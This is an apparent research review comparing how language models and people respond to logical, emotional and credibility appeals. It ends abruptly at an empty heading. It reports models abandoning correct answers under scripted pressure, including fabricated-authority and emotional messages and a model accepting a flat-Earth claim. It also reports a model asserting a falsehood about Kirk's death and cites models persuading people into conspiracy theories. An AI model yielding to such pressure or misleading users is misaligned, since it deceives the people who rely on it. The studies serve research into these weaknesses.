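# How language models and people respond to logical, emotional and credibility appeals

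## The three appeals and the ways of measuring persuasion

Persuasion is the attempt to use a message to change what someone believes, wants or does. Writers on rhetoric traditionally divide persuasive appeals into three kinds. Logos is an appeal to reason through argument, facts, statistics or causes. Pathos is an appeal to the audience's emotions, empathy or sense of identification. Ethos is an appeal to the credibility of the speaker or of a source the speaker cites. Researchers now apply the same division to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write persuasive messages and, in many experiments, also stand in for the people receiving them. A stand-in is only useful if it responds to the three appeals roughly as people do. This is hard to test because research teams disagree about what counts as each appeal (especially ethos), who should judge, and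 what to measure.

The three appeals come from Aristotle's *Rhetoric*. In the English translation that Ellopos hosts, Aristotle names three kinds of persuasion that a speaker creates by speaking: one depends on the speaker's personal character, one on putting the audience into a certain frame of mind, and one on proof "or apparent proof". An appeal to reason therefore need not be sound to count as one. Aristotle separates these three from things the speaker merely finds and uses, such as witnesses and written contracts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* places the second kind, pathos, in the emotional state of the listener, so sounding upset is not enough to make an appeal to pathos. Reed College's *Aristotle & Persuasion*, a teaching handout, lists among its forms inciting fear, claiming pity and arousing hostility towards an opponent.

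Researchers now turn these ideas into yes-or-no questions about a text. In *Analyzing the Semantic Types of Claims and Premises*, Hidey, Musi and colleagues (2017) wrote definitions and example sentences that other teams still use. Their material came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) adapted those examples into instructions for the language model GPT-5.1, which labelled whole replies from the forum.

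An invented message shows the scheme at work. Suppose someone wants a town to lower the speed limit outside its school:

- Logos: "Lower the limit. A slower car needs less road to stop, so fewer drivers will hit a child who steps out."
- Pathos: "Lower the limit. Imagine your own child stepping off that kerb as a car comes round the bend."
- Ethos: "Lower the limit. I have worked as the crossing guard there for eleven years."

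Even in these examples, the categories overlap. The logos version mentions a child under a car, and Hidey and colleagues' example of pathos is a fairly dry warning about antibiotics and the next generation, so a coder could reasonably label either text as both logos and pathos. Both teams allow for this by letting one text carry several labels.

Other researchers divide the appeals differently. Ji, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalizable Rhetorical Strategy Annotation Model Using LLM-based Debate Simulation and Labelling*, complain that earlier work used "logos" sometimes for evidence and sometimes for reasoning. They split logos into causal and empirical arguments, and affective arguments into emotional and moral ones. *Persua* (2022), which also drew on ChangeMyView, labels evidence separately from logos, and its annotators were at first unsure how to tell the two apart. Gong,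 Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Index*, put politeness and writing style under ethos, and scarcity and urgency under pathos.

### Four things called ethos

Ethos causes the most trouble, because researchers use the one word for at least four different things.

| Sense of ethos | The speed-limit message | How coding schemes treat it |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker's own experience | "I have worked as the crossing guard there for eleven years." | Ethos for Hidey and colleagues, Chen and colleagues and *Persua* |
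| A cited authority | "The national road safety institute recommends it." | Ethos for Hidey and colleagues and Chen and colleagues; empirical argument for Ji and colleagues; excluded in *Persua* |
| A label the experimenter attaches | The same text under the line "Written by a traffic engineer" | Invisible to anyone who codes only the text |
| A human or AI authorship label | The same text under the line "Written by an AI" | Invisible to anyone who codes only the text |

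Some researchers use only the second sense. Wu, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Decoding Human and AI Persuasion in National College Debate*, scored ethos by "borrowed authority" from experts and organisations, and by whether a cited article had passed peer review. In Aristotle's classification, citing an expert seems closer to calling a witness than to showing the speaker's own character.

The difference matters for working out what caused a response. A writer who adds eleven years at the crossing, or an institute's recommendation, also adds words and possibly information, so a stronger response might have little to do with credibility. An experimenter who changes only the line above the message keeps the message itself the same. That line is a source cue, meaning any information about who is speaking, and the change it causes in the verdict is credibility weighting in the strict sense. An authorship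 label is an unusual source cue because it identifies what kind of thing wrote the message without claiming any expertise. Even so, *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of experiments by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), cites work by Teigen and colleagues in which labelling political arguments as AI-generated could reduce their persuasive impact.

The elaboration likelihood model is a standard account in psychology of when source cues should matter to people. It is named for the amount of thought ("elaboration") a reader is likely to give a message. Readers who are motivated to think take the central route and weigh the arguments, while those who are not take a peripheral route and rely on cues such as the source's standing. For example, a parent with a child at the school would consider stopping distances, while a visitor passing through might just trust the crossing guard.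 Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) reported that argument quality counted for more when people had a personal stake in the issue, and the source's expertise counted for more when they had none.

Gong and colleagues' framework comes close to equating logos with the central route and the other two appeals with the peripheral one. But they also note that uninvolved readers can use the number of reasons as a shortcut, because they assume a long argument is a strong one. A long, reasoned message may therefore succeed even if nobody weighed its reasons.

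### Who gives the verdict

Every persuasion experiment has a persuader, who produces the message, a target, whose belief the message is meant to change, and a judge, who gives the recorded verdict. The judge may or may not be the target.

The most direct judge of persuasion is the person whose own view may have changed. On ChangeMyView this is the original poster, who awards a delta to a reply that changed their view. In a survey experiment it is a participant who states an opinion before and after reading. Chen and colleagues point out that posters give the same delta for a partial concession as for a complete reversal, and that a reply without a delta may have helped to persuade the poster later in the thread.

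People can also rate how convincing a message seems to them as onlookers. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), crowd workers compared pairs of debaters on rhetorical appeal, while an automated procedure based on formal argumentation theory determined the winner on logic.

Models fill the remaining roles. In one role, the model is a simulated target. Chen and colleagues told the model that it had written the original post, showed it a reply, and asked whether the reply had changed its view, meaning that the claim as posted no longer fully represented what it believed. In the other role, the model predicts someone else's reaction. For this, they told the model that it was an impartial outside observer and asked whether the reply had changed the poster's view, keeping the threshold and nearly all the wording the same. The two roles produce different answers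 but are easy to confuse in a summary of results.

Finally, a model can score the text itself, without measuring anyone's reaction to it. *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of persuasive dialogue, checked such a grader against real deltas and reports high ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful reply scores above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. This is encouraging, but ROC-AUC only tests ranking, so a grader could order replies well and still set the threshold for "persuaded" far too low. The evidence is weaker for the benchmark's counselling half, because the source data contained no patient reactions and the grader could only be compared with expert ratings.

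A reader's rating of a message does not measure whether it changed their belief. Measuring that change requires some knowledge of what the reader thought beforehand. A parent who already wants the lower limit may rate the message highly without changing their view, while an opponent may call it weak but still move from firmly against to unsure. Noels and colleagues list belief, attitude and behaviour change separately from perceived effectiveness.

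Two of the studies they survey may show a difference between how persuasive people judge a message to be and how effective it is. Simchon and colleagues found that people judged political advertisements more persuasive when the text matched their personality, while Hackenburg and Margetts found that tailored messages were not necessarily more effective than good generic ones. The experiments tailored their messages in different ways, so this is weak evidence at most.

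Ratings are also noisy. In the crowd comparison of debaters, agreement between raters was 0.188 on persuasiveness and 0.04 on how confident a debater seemed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers treat this as a sign that persuasiveness is subjective, but they report that the overall ranking of the 22 debaters stayed stable. Averages over many raters may be dependable even when one person's rating of one exchange tells us very little.

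### The numbers researchers report

Suppose a judge reads 100 messages and counts 50 of them as having changed a view, an acceptance rate of 50%. The judge then reads the same messages with an expert's name attached and counts 60. The first three measures below describe this result in different units, and the last two use separate invented figures.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
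| Percentage-point difference | One rate minus the other | 60% − 50% = 10 points |
| Odds ratio | The odds of acceptance (accepted ÷ rejected) in one condition, divided by the odds in the other | (60 ÷ 40) ÷ (50 ÷ 50) = 1.5 |
| Log-odds | The natural logarithm of the odds | ln(60 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.41, against ln(50 ÷ 50) = 0 |
| Cohen's kappa (κ) | (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) | Two judges agree on 70% of items where chance gives 50%: 0.20 ÷ 0.50 = 0.4 |
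| Partial eta squared | Variation due to one factor ÷ (that variation + unexplained variation) | 6 ÷ (6 + 94) = 0.06 |

Yes-or-no verdicts are usually analyzed with logistic regression, which reports effects in log-odds. A difference of 0.41 in log-odds is equivalent to an odds ratio of 1.5. The change in percentage points for a given odds ratio depends on the starting rate. Partial eta squared applies to experiments with numerical ratings and measures the share of variation associated with one factor after setting aside the variation explained by the other factors.

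Kappa, by contrast, measures whether two judges pick out the same items. A person and a model could each accept half of all messages and still have a kappa of zero if the two halves overlapped only as much as chance would predict.

### How reliably people can label the appeals

Kappa also shows that the labels "logos", "pathos" and "ethos" are moderately reliable under good conditions. Two members of Chen and colleagues' team labelled the same 100 replies and reached a kappa of 0.660. GPT-5.1's labels agreed with one of them at 0.570 and with the other at 0.735, so the model agreed with the humans about as well as they agreed with each other. A second model, GLM-5.2, agreed with GPT-5.1 at 0.817 over the full set. This closer agreement does not necessarily make the models' labels more reliable, since the models may share an interpretation that people do not.

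Hidey and colleagues obtained 0.73 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa. But they compared a crowd's majority vote with their most expert annotator, and a majority vote hides much of the disagreement between individuals. Ethos also appeared in only 3% of their sentences, compared with 44% for logos and 29% for pathos, so the overall figure is weak evidence of agreement on ethos.

Larger groups of lightly trained people agree much less. Ji and colleagues recruited 355 college-educated participants, trained and quizzed them on the definitions, and had them rate debate arguments on a five-point scale for each strategy. Average kappa was 0.148. The researchers attribute the low agreement to the fine scale, but collapsing it to yes or no raised kappa only to 0.321, so the scale cannot be the whole explanation. A single model's ratings correlated better with the human consensus (0.514)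 than a single person's did (0.330).

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. In *Ethos and Pathos in Online Group Discussions*, Gajewska, Konat and colleagues (2024) built PolarIs, a corpus of 15,588 sentences in which ethos means praise of or attack on *anyone's* character, which is not one of the four senses above. Average agreement on whether a sentence contained ethos was 0.67. When two annotators had both spotted it, agreement on whether it was praise or attack rose to 0.88. Annotators had the most difficulty with irony, questions and reported speech.

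In *How Ethos and Pathos Appeals Resonate in Reader Interpretations*, Gajewska, Budzynska and colleagues (2026) applied the PolarIs definitions to texts from ChangeMyView. Two experts labelled 100 texts and agreed on 71% of them for ethos and 69% for pathos, with kappas of 0.5 and 0.4. The team warns that a few rare labels in a small sample can lower kappa. They also trained classifiers on PolarIs and tested them on another collection, where ethos means citing an authority such as a Nobel laureate. The ethos classifier's F1, an accuracy score with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.93 to 0.64. The team attributes this to the different definitions, which is plausible for ethos. But the pathos classifier's F1 fell further, from 0.90 to 0.54, so something else must have changed, perhaps the style of the texts, since GPT-4 wrote those in the second collection.

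That 2026 study mainly examined whether readers retain a sentence's appeal, using 9,851 restatements in which readers said what 2,018 sentences meant. The restatements kept the original's ethos label 74.2% of the time and its pathos label 70.4% of the time, and every reader preserved both in only 15.9% of sentences. However, software assigned these labels, and its two component models had F1 scores between 0.64 and 0.73 against the experts, so some of the apparent loss is presumably mislabelling. Mislabelling presumably also partly explains why neutral sentences kept their labels more often, because neutral is by far the most common label and random errors would also produce matches there.

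Real differences between readers probably account for part of the gap. When the team reviewed the mismatches by hand, they attributed many to readers' values and party loyalties. *ARGUS* (2026) makes a similar argument about a related label, whether a comment tells a story. Agreement was 0.40 overall, but 0.50 and 0.61 within two groups of like-minded annotators. However, the researchers formed those groups from annotators who agreed with each other, which would tend to raise agreement within each group even if the disagreements were mostly noise.

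## The same arguments judged by people and by models

Chen and colleagues asked eight language models to judge ChangeMyView replies that posters had already accepted or passed over. They conclude that models give too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to credibility. Their data reasonably support the claim about emotional appeals. The claim about credibility is weaker because it relies on small groups of replies and on a comparison that doesn't separate favoring one appeal from being easy to persuade in general.

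### How the comparison works

The replies come from a public collection of threads that Chenhao Tan and colleagues assembled in 2016. Chen and colleagues looked for posts whose author had given a delta to a direct reply. They excluded deltas that came only after further discussion, so each success can be attributed to a single reply. They paired each successful reply with a random unsuccessful one from the same thread, which gave them 3,016 pairs of replies to 2,262 posts.

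Each model played the poster and read one reply at a time, without seeing the other reply in the pair. It answered yes or no and gave a short justification. All eight models were less likely to accept a reply when they played an observer, but the figures below come from the poster role.

Because the researchers selected the replies in pairs, real posters had accepted exactly half of the 6,032 replies, both overall and under each post. This fixed rate matters for almost every result. The models could accept any share of the replies.

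### How often the models agreed with the posters

Cohen's kappa between model and poster ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. These values are easy to translate. When one judge accepts exactly half of the items, chance agreement is 50% no matter how often the other judge says yes, so:

κ = (agreement − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 1 − 2 × error rate

The lowest error rate was 41.1%, which corresponds to GPT-5.5's kappa of 0.178 (1 − 2 × 0.411). The best model matched the posters on 58.9% of replies and the worst on about 54%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

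The eight models' error rates ranged only from 41.1% to 46.1%, but the models made different kinds of mistakes. Chen and colleagues call a model resistant if it mostly errs by rejecting replies that worked, and receptive if it mostly errs by accepting replies that failed. GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-72B and GLM-4.7 were resistant. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, Qwen2.5-32B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 were receptive, and MiniMax-M2.5 was balanced. The table below shows acceptance rates, calculated from the published error figures, for the most resistant model, the most receptive model and the balanced one.

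| Model | Accepted, of replies that worked | Accepted, of replies that failed | Accepted overall | Kappa with posters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 38.2% | 26.8% | 32.5% | 0.11 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 56.6% | 43.6% | 50.1% | 0.13 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 84.0% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 0.09 |

Gemini accepted three-quarters of the replies that had not earned a delta. Almost any persuader would look impressive with Gemini as the simulated target, and the same persuader would look weak with GLM-4.7. Yet the two models are about equally bad at identifying which replies earned a delta.

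Random variation in the models' answers explains little of this. Seven of the eight models gave highly consistent verdicts across three runs of the experiment, with agreement of 0.739 to 0.900 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of judgments. The eighth, MiniMax-M2.5, scored 0.438 and gave the same answer in all three runs for only 58.5% of replies.

The low kappas less clearly show a difference between models and people in general. Only the poster judged the replies to each post. A poster's reaction depends on their background, their mood and what they have heard before, while the models had only the post to go on. Another Reddit user guessing which replies earned a delta might also be right only 55% or 60% of the time. The study shows that these models are poor stand-ins for a particular poster, but it doesn't show how much better another person would do.

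The models agreed with each other more than any of them agreed with the posters. Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.190 to 0.548. The lowest figure, for GLM-4.7 and Gemini, understates how alike they are, because kappa's maximum is lower when two judges accept at very different rates. GLM-4.7 accepted 32.5% of replies and Gemini 79.6%, so their kappa could not have exceeded about 0.22. A kappa of 0.190 implies that Gemini accepted about 97% of the replies that GLM-4.7 accepted. The two models appear to rank replies in a similar order but apply different thresholds for accepting them. Their kappas with the posters are far below the maximums their acceptance rates allow (about 0.65 for GLM-4.7 and 0.41 for Gemini), so a badly placed threshold can't explain most of their disagreement with people.

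This also means that a panel of several models would not help much, because averaging removes errors that differ from model to model, and these models seem to make many of the same errors.

### Which features of the wording mattered

Chen and colleagues measured nine features of each post and reply, then ran separate logistic regressions on the posters' verdicts and the models' verdicts to find out what each depended on. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that judges accepted replies more often when the feature was stronger. An asterisk marks an effect that was not reliably distinguishable from zero.

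| Feature of the reply | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Contains a link | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Uses different vocabulary from the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Definitive words ("certainly", "nothing") | 1.07 | 1.01* |
| "We" and "our" | 1.03* | 0.90 |
| Bullet points or numbered lists | 1.06* | 1.05 |

People and models agree on the strongest feature, since both accept longer replies more often. They also both favour replies with links.

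People and models disagree most clearly about novelty, which the researchers measured by counting the content words that the post and the reply share. People preferred replies that brought in new vocabulary, while models preferred replies that stayed close to the post. If a post argues that lower speed limits only annoy drivers, a reply about how deaf children cross roads shares fewer words with it than a reply about drivers' annoyance. These results suggest that the reply about deaf children would have a better chance with a person than with a model. The measure is crude, because a reply can make a new point in the post's own words, but both effects are statistically reliable.

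People and models differ less in their response to "we" language. A phrase like "we all want a safe street" had no detectable effect on people and made models slightly less likely to favor a reply. The researchers suggest that such phrases make an argument seem less forceful. This explanation is a guess, but the effect on models also appeared in a larger regression with 40 features. None of the features had a reliable effect on people, probably in part because many of them overlap.

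The evidence that assertive wording sways people more than models is weaker. The effect is reliable only for people, but the odds ratios are only 1.07 for people and 1.01 for models, and the researchers don't report testing whether they differ. The formatting results show why such a test matters. The researchers describe models as more responsive to bullet points and lists, but the estimated effect is slightly larger for people. It is statistically significant only for models, whose regression pools eight verdicts on every reply and so has eight times as much data.

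Chen and colleagues also conclude that longer original posts are harder to overturn for people (odds ratio 0.95) and even harder for models (0.83). The human result is difficult to interpret because the replies were paired, so people accepted exactly half of those sampled under every post. Post length therefore cannot predict people's verdicts on its own, and the 0.95 must come from how post length relates to other features in the regression, such as reply length. The same problem affects their finding that first-person words in the post ("I", "my") influence models but not people, because the design pushes the human odds ratio towards 1 regardless of how posters behave.

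The researchers sorted the posts into claims of fact, value and policy, and the models agreed with posters about equally badly on all three. Noisy labels may have hidden a real difference, though, because two team members who sorted 100 posts by hand agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.450.

### Persuasion rates by appeal

GPT-5.1, which labelled the appeals, found logos in about 97% of the replies. Logos appeared alone in 40.9%, with pathos in 25.8%, with ethos in 15.4%, and with both in 15.2%. Pathos alone accounted for 1.0% of replies and ethos alone for 0.2%. People on ChangeMyView almost always give reasons, so the forum has very few replies that appeal only to emotion or only to credibility.

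Chen and colleagues report these persuasion rates. The counts are calculated from their percentages, and the intervals are rough 95% ranges for the human rates, based on those counts.

| Appeals in the reply | Replies | Accepted by people | Interval for people | Accepted by models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathos only | about 60 | 41.67% | 30–54% | 24.34% |
| Ethos only | about 13 | 30.77% | 13–58% | 29.65% |
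| Ethos and pathos | under 100 | 42.86% | 34–53% or wider | 49.08% |
| All three | about 918 | 57.08% | 54–60% | 65.93% |

Models also accepted 50.1% of the replies that used logos alone. For people, the paper gives only a chart of the rates for logos alone, logos with pathos, and logos with ethos. Because people's overall rate has to be 50%, those three groups together must average about 49%.

#### Is the difference about the appeals?

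The ethos-only row has only 13 replies, too few for a useful comparison. Four of them earned deltas, and one more would have raised the human rate by nearly eight points. The models' rate of 29.65% is almost the same as the human rate, but the true difference could still be large in either direction.

In the other rows, a model's acceptance rate for an appeal reflects its general readiness to agree as well as any preference for that appeal. A judge with the same preferences as people, but 35% higher odds of accepting any reply, would accept about 64% of the replies with all three appeals, compared with 57% for people. Someone who looked only at that row might conclude that the judge overvalues credibility, when it is just easier to persuade.

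Something like this probably explains part of the gap for real models. The team reports that combined appeals do better with people than single ones, so the human rate for logos alone should be somewhat below the 49% average. Models accepted 50.1% of logos-only replies. They therefore seem to accept more than people do even without an appeal to credibility, and ethos could explain only the remainder of the gap for replies that use all three appeals. The model average also covers very different judges, from GLM-4.7, which accepted a third of all replies, to Gemini, which accepted four-fifths.

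The pathos gap is harder to explain this way. A judge that was easier to persuade across the board should accept more pathos-only replies than people do, about 49% for the imaginary judge above. The models accepted 24.34%, below the entire human interval. With only 60 replies, the size of the gap is very uncertain, but the gap probably isn't due to chance alone.

The best evidence for the credibility claim comes from comparing each kind of judge with itself, since general readiness then matters much less. The models' rate roughly doubles from 24.34% for pathos-only replies to 49.08% for replies with both ethos and pathos, while the human rate barely changes, from 41.67% to 42.86%. This fits the idea that credibility matters more to models. But both groups of replies are small, and the true human change could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 18. The two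 groups also contain different replies, and people who mention their experience usually describe some of it, so the models may have responded to the extra information.

A better test would fit one regression to the judgments of both people and models, with a term for how readily each judge is persuaded in general, and check whether the effect of each appeal differs between the two groups. So far, there is moderate evidence that these models undervalue purely emotional replies and weak evidence that they overvalue credibility.

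#### Do appeals add up?

Chen and colleagues also conclude that appeals work better in combination, for both people and models. Replies with all three appeals had the highest rates in both groups. The team describes ethos as an amplifier that has little effect alone but strengthens the appeals it is combined with.

Length could explain some or even most of the benefit of combining appeals. A long reply has more room for a statistic, a personal story and a frightening scenario, so GPT-5.1 is more likely to find all three appeals in it. Longer replies also did better with both people and models, and the researchers describe no adjustment for length in their rates by appeal. The amplifier idea fits people less well than models, because adding ethos to pathos raised the human rate by only about one point.

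Length doesn't explain the pathos gap as easily. Length affects people slightly more than models, so if pathos-only replies tend to be short, that should have lowered their acceptance rate with people at least as much as with models. But the models' rate was the unusually low one.

#### Can the labels be trusted?

The team checked GPT-5.1's labels against two human annotators and a second model, with the moderately good results described earlier (a kappa of 0.660 between the two people). But the check used 100 random replies, which would include about one pathos-only reply and probably no ethos-only replies. It therefore provides almost no evidence of how accurate the labels are for those two groups, where accuracy matters most.

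Small labelling errors could greatly affect those groups. About 1,560 replies contain logos and pathos but not ethos. If GPT-5.1 missed the logical argument in 2% of these, it would add about 31 replies to the pathos-only group, half of its total. Such errors would probably make the gap between people and models look smaller than it is, because the mislabelled replies would behave like ordinary ones. They are therefore not a good reason to dismiss the gap, but they make it hard to say what kind of text produced it.

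Finally, the posters are an unusual group. They had publicly invited others to change their minds, and the team expects them to be mostly young, English-speaking and politically engaged. A forum devoted to argument may also attract people who are less moved by emotion than most. If so, the pathos gap would be larger with a more typical audience.

### Pressing false claims on models

Other experiments have a model write messages for each type of appeal, which provides much larger samples. They test whether a model will give up a correct answer, rather than whether it will revise an opinion.

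Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The Earth is Flat because…*, introduced the method. They collected factual questions that GPT-4 could answer, and had GPT-4 write a false claim for each one along with three logical, three credibility and three emotional messages in its support. One question asks who in the Bible was swallowed by a whale. The correct answer is Jonah, and the messages argue for Noah:

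- The logical message says that the only whale big enough to swallow a man was extinct by Jonah's time.
- The credibility message comes from someone who claims to have spent a lifetime studying Aramaic, Hebrew and Greek, and who blames a "linguistic anomaly" for the confusion.
- The emotional message asks the reader to imagine people's surprise on hearing that Noah had survived both a flood and a whale.

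Each conversation lasted up to four turns. The persuader stated only the false claim in the first turn and used one type of message in the rest. A fourth type of conversation just repeated the claim. After each turn, the researchers asked the original question again and then removed that exchange from the conversation, so that the model had no record of being tested. They did this because models often agreed politely in conversation without changing their answer. Their main measure was the share of initially correct answers that became wrong by the end, not counting switches to "don't know".

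The researchers tested five models on four sets of questions, for a total of 20 comparisons. Logical messages misled the model most often in 15 comparisons, and credibility messages did so in the other 5. Emotional messages and repetition never ranked first. These counts don't show how large the differences were.

The models are now outdated. On average across the question sets, GPT-4 gave up 20.7% of its correct answers, the 2023 version of ChatGPT 50.1%, and Llama-2-7B-chat 78.2%.

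Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Belief Systems?*, repeated the procedure with six later models, with GPT-4o writing the messages. They used 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general facts, medical research and whether a short text contained implicit hate speech. They measured robustness, the percentage of initially correct answers that the model kept through all four turns. Among other variations, they added a note that gave the persuader a supervisory role. Each cell in the table gives robustness without the note, then with it.

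| Model | General facts | Medical research | Implicit hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0 → 82.5 | 42.9 → 42.1 | 88.2 → 80.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.5 → 65.8 | 28.2 → 23.5 | 21.0 → 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.9 → 50.4 | 28.8 → 26.3 | 61.1 → 56.7 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 45.3 → 31.6 | 12.7 → 2.4 | 7.2 → 3.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.9 → 27.4 | 4.7 → 21.4 | 45.5 → 75.4 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 4.3 → 5.0 | 1.5 → 1.6 | 4.7 → 4.7 |

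All of these figures are averages across the logical, credibility, emotional and repetition conversations. The separate results for each type appear only as curves in charts, so the tables can't confirm or refute the earlier ranking of the appeals.

The supervisory note, a claim of authority, lowered robustness on all three kinds of question for four of the six models, sometimes by only about a point. It had no effect on Llama 3.2-3B, which had almost no robustness to lose, and it made Mistral 7B much harder to mislead. Rewriting the messages to include statistics also had mixed effects. On the medical questions, for instance, it cut GPT-4o-mini's robustness from 42.9% to 28.2% but raised Mistral 7B's from 4.7% to 21.5%.

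GPT-4o-mini tops the table, but it had an advantage over the other models because the researchers kept only questions that it answered with at least 95% confidence. They cite its robustness as evidence that GPT-4o's messages are not especially effective on models from the same family, but this selection of questions weakens that argument.

A more basic problem with both experiments as tests of the three appeals is that every conversation opens with the bare claim, so a model can change its answer before it has read any appeal. In conversations where models also reported their confidence, Huang and colleagues found that 61.8% of answer changes came in the first turn. The figure was 82.5% for Llama 3.2-3B and 19.4% for GPT-4o-mini. For most of these models, then, most of what the experiment counts as persuasion is a response to a false claim introduced only by "I believe", and the choice of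 appeal can affect only the remaining answers.

This is another form of the readiness problem in the ChangeMyView data, and instructions can greatly change readiness. On questions from the set that had previously misled models, GPT-4o-mini's robustness rose from 60.1% to 95.0% when the researchers told it to keep to correct answers despite persuasive arguments. Asking models to state their confidence with each answer lowered average robustness in 12 of 18 combinations of model and question type. Neither change involved the persuader's messages. The published version, *Vulnerability of LLMs’ Stated Belief?* (2026), replaces "belief systems" in the title with "stated belief", which seems a fairer description of something that a line of instructions can change so much.

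Other work suggests that newer or larger models still have this weakness. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, by Tan, Chin and colleagues, reports that GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, was only 27.32% under sustained misleading persuasion. Emotional pressure can also work on a model, although emotional messages never won in the 2023 experiment. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) includes a conversation in which DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2 at first resisted the claim that the Earth is flat, then accepted it after the user made the exchange about personal trust. One conversation doesn't show how often this happens, but it points to a limit of messages written in advance, which can describe a moving scene but can't build a relationship with the target or respond to what it says.

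#### What is missing without human readers

Neither Xu and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues tested whether their persuasive messages changed people's answers. The poor record of emotional messages may have more to do with the messages than with the models, so it does not necessarily confirm the pathos gap on ChangeMyView. When the question is who was swallowed by a whale, an invented fact about whale species is at least relevant to the answer, while a description of astonished listeners is not. The researchers let the message-writing model make up facts, and people who couldn't check them might also find the logical version the most convincing.

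The appeals also overlap. The expert in ancient languages offers a reason (the linguistic anomaly) as well as a credential, so if the credibility appeal wins, it could be partly because of the reason.

The overall rates have no human benchmark for the same reason. GPT-4 abandoned about a fifth of its correct answers, but that doesn't show it is more gullible than people. Nobody knows how many people who remember the story of Jonah would switch their answer to Noah after four confident messages. To compare the appeals properly, researchers would need to give the same messages to people who start with the right answer and ask them the question again after every turn.

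## Logical argument and evidence

A logical appeal can work without being a good argument. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, logical messages usually misled models most, even though they could rest on invented facts, such as the one about extinct whales. Almost all the ChangeMyView replies contained reasons of some kind, so we can't tell from them whether people are any harder to fool. Other experiments better separate good reasoning from the appearance of it, though none does so completely.

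### Facts and arguments put to people

In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans who believed conspiracy theories about two shootings: the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 (472 people) and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 people). Within days of each event, about half of them discussed their theory with a language model instructed to talk them out of it using evidence. Another quarter read a list of 15 checked facts about the event, and the rest debated with a model whether cats or dogs make better companions.

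Participants rated their belief in their own theory from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation or list. The evidence-based conversation lowered belief by 7.0 points (Trump) and 7.5 points (Kirk) more than the conversation about pets, and by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list of facts. These differences imply that the list lowered belief by only about one point more than the conversation about pets.

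So facts on a page did very little. An obvious explanation is that a conversation lets the model answer each person's particular reasons, but another experiment makes this less convincing. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had GPT-4 argue against people's views on immigration (1,862 people) or on the role of teachers' politics in the classroom (1,819 people). They randomly assigned each participant to a control condition or to one of four approaches:

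- a single generic message;
- a single message tailored to the participant's traits and beliefs;
- a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case;
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which GPT-4 tried to draw out the participant's own reasons for changing position.

The typical shift was 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The first three approaches worked about equally well, and the experiments were large enough to detect differences of about two points. Neither tailoring nor conversation seems to have added much. This counts somewhat against the elaboration likelihood model, if discussing an issue makes people think harder about it.

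The two results may differ because the generic message made an argument, while the list only gave facts. People who read the list had to work out what the facts implied about their theory. Facts may persuade mainly when someone explains why they count against the belief. The motivational interviews fit this idea, since they were the only approach in which GPT-4 supplied no arguments. They often had the weakest effect, and on immigration they had no reliable effect. But neither team tested the idea directly, and people may instead have skimmed the list.

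Argyle and colleagues think their results fit the view that the quality of an argument matters more than tailoring or engagement. That may be true, but they deliberately kept the arguments much the same across approaches, so their experiments can't show what a better argument would have achieved.

#### What the model did in the conspiracy conversations

Costello and colleagues also split the model's side of each conversation into sentences and had GPT-4o label the strategies in each. They coded "rational persuasion" (facts, evidence and reasoning) separately from "credible sources", and a sentence could carry both labels. On a sample of 300 sentences, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human coders at a kappa of 0.62.

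The mix of strategies depended on how much the public knew. Almost nothing was publicly known about the motives of the man who shot at Trump. In conversations about that shooting, the share of sentences using rational persuasion was 9.7 percentage points lower than in earlier conversations about long-established conspiracy theories, and the share pointing to credible sources was 6.2 points higher. The mix in the Kirk conversations was close to the earlier pattern. Yet belief fell by about the same amount in both sets of conversations.

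This counts a little against the idea that more factual sentences mean more persuasion, but the two experiments used different model versions, people and events, and neither randomized the strategies. The team cites earlier experiments that did vary the model's instructions and found that facts and evidence were the key factor. Those experiments are better evidence on this point.

The labels also match logos and ethos only loosely. Pointing out that there is no evidence of a wider plot counts as rational persuasion. The team's example of "credible sources" advises people to check what they see online against trusted sources, which is advice about judging evidence rather than an appeal to an authority's standing to support a claim.

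These results don't show that people were responding to the truth of the evidence. In 34 of the Kirk conversations, the model wrongly claimed that Kirk had not been murdered, though only seven of these involved people in the main analysis. Costello and colleagues also cite work in which models used the same approach to talk people into established conspiracy theories. If the approach works in both directions, accuracy can't fully explain its effect.

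### Model judges in hard legal cases

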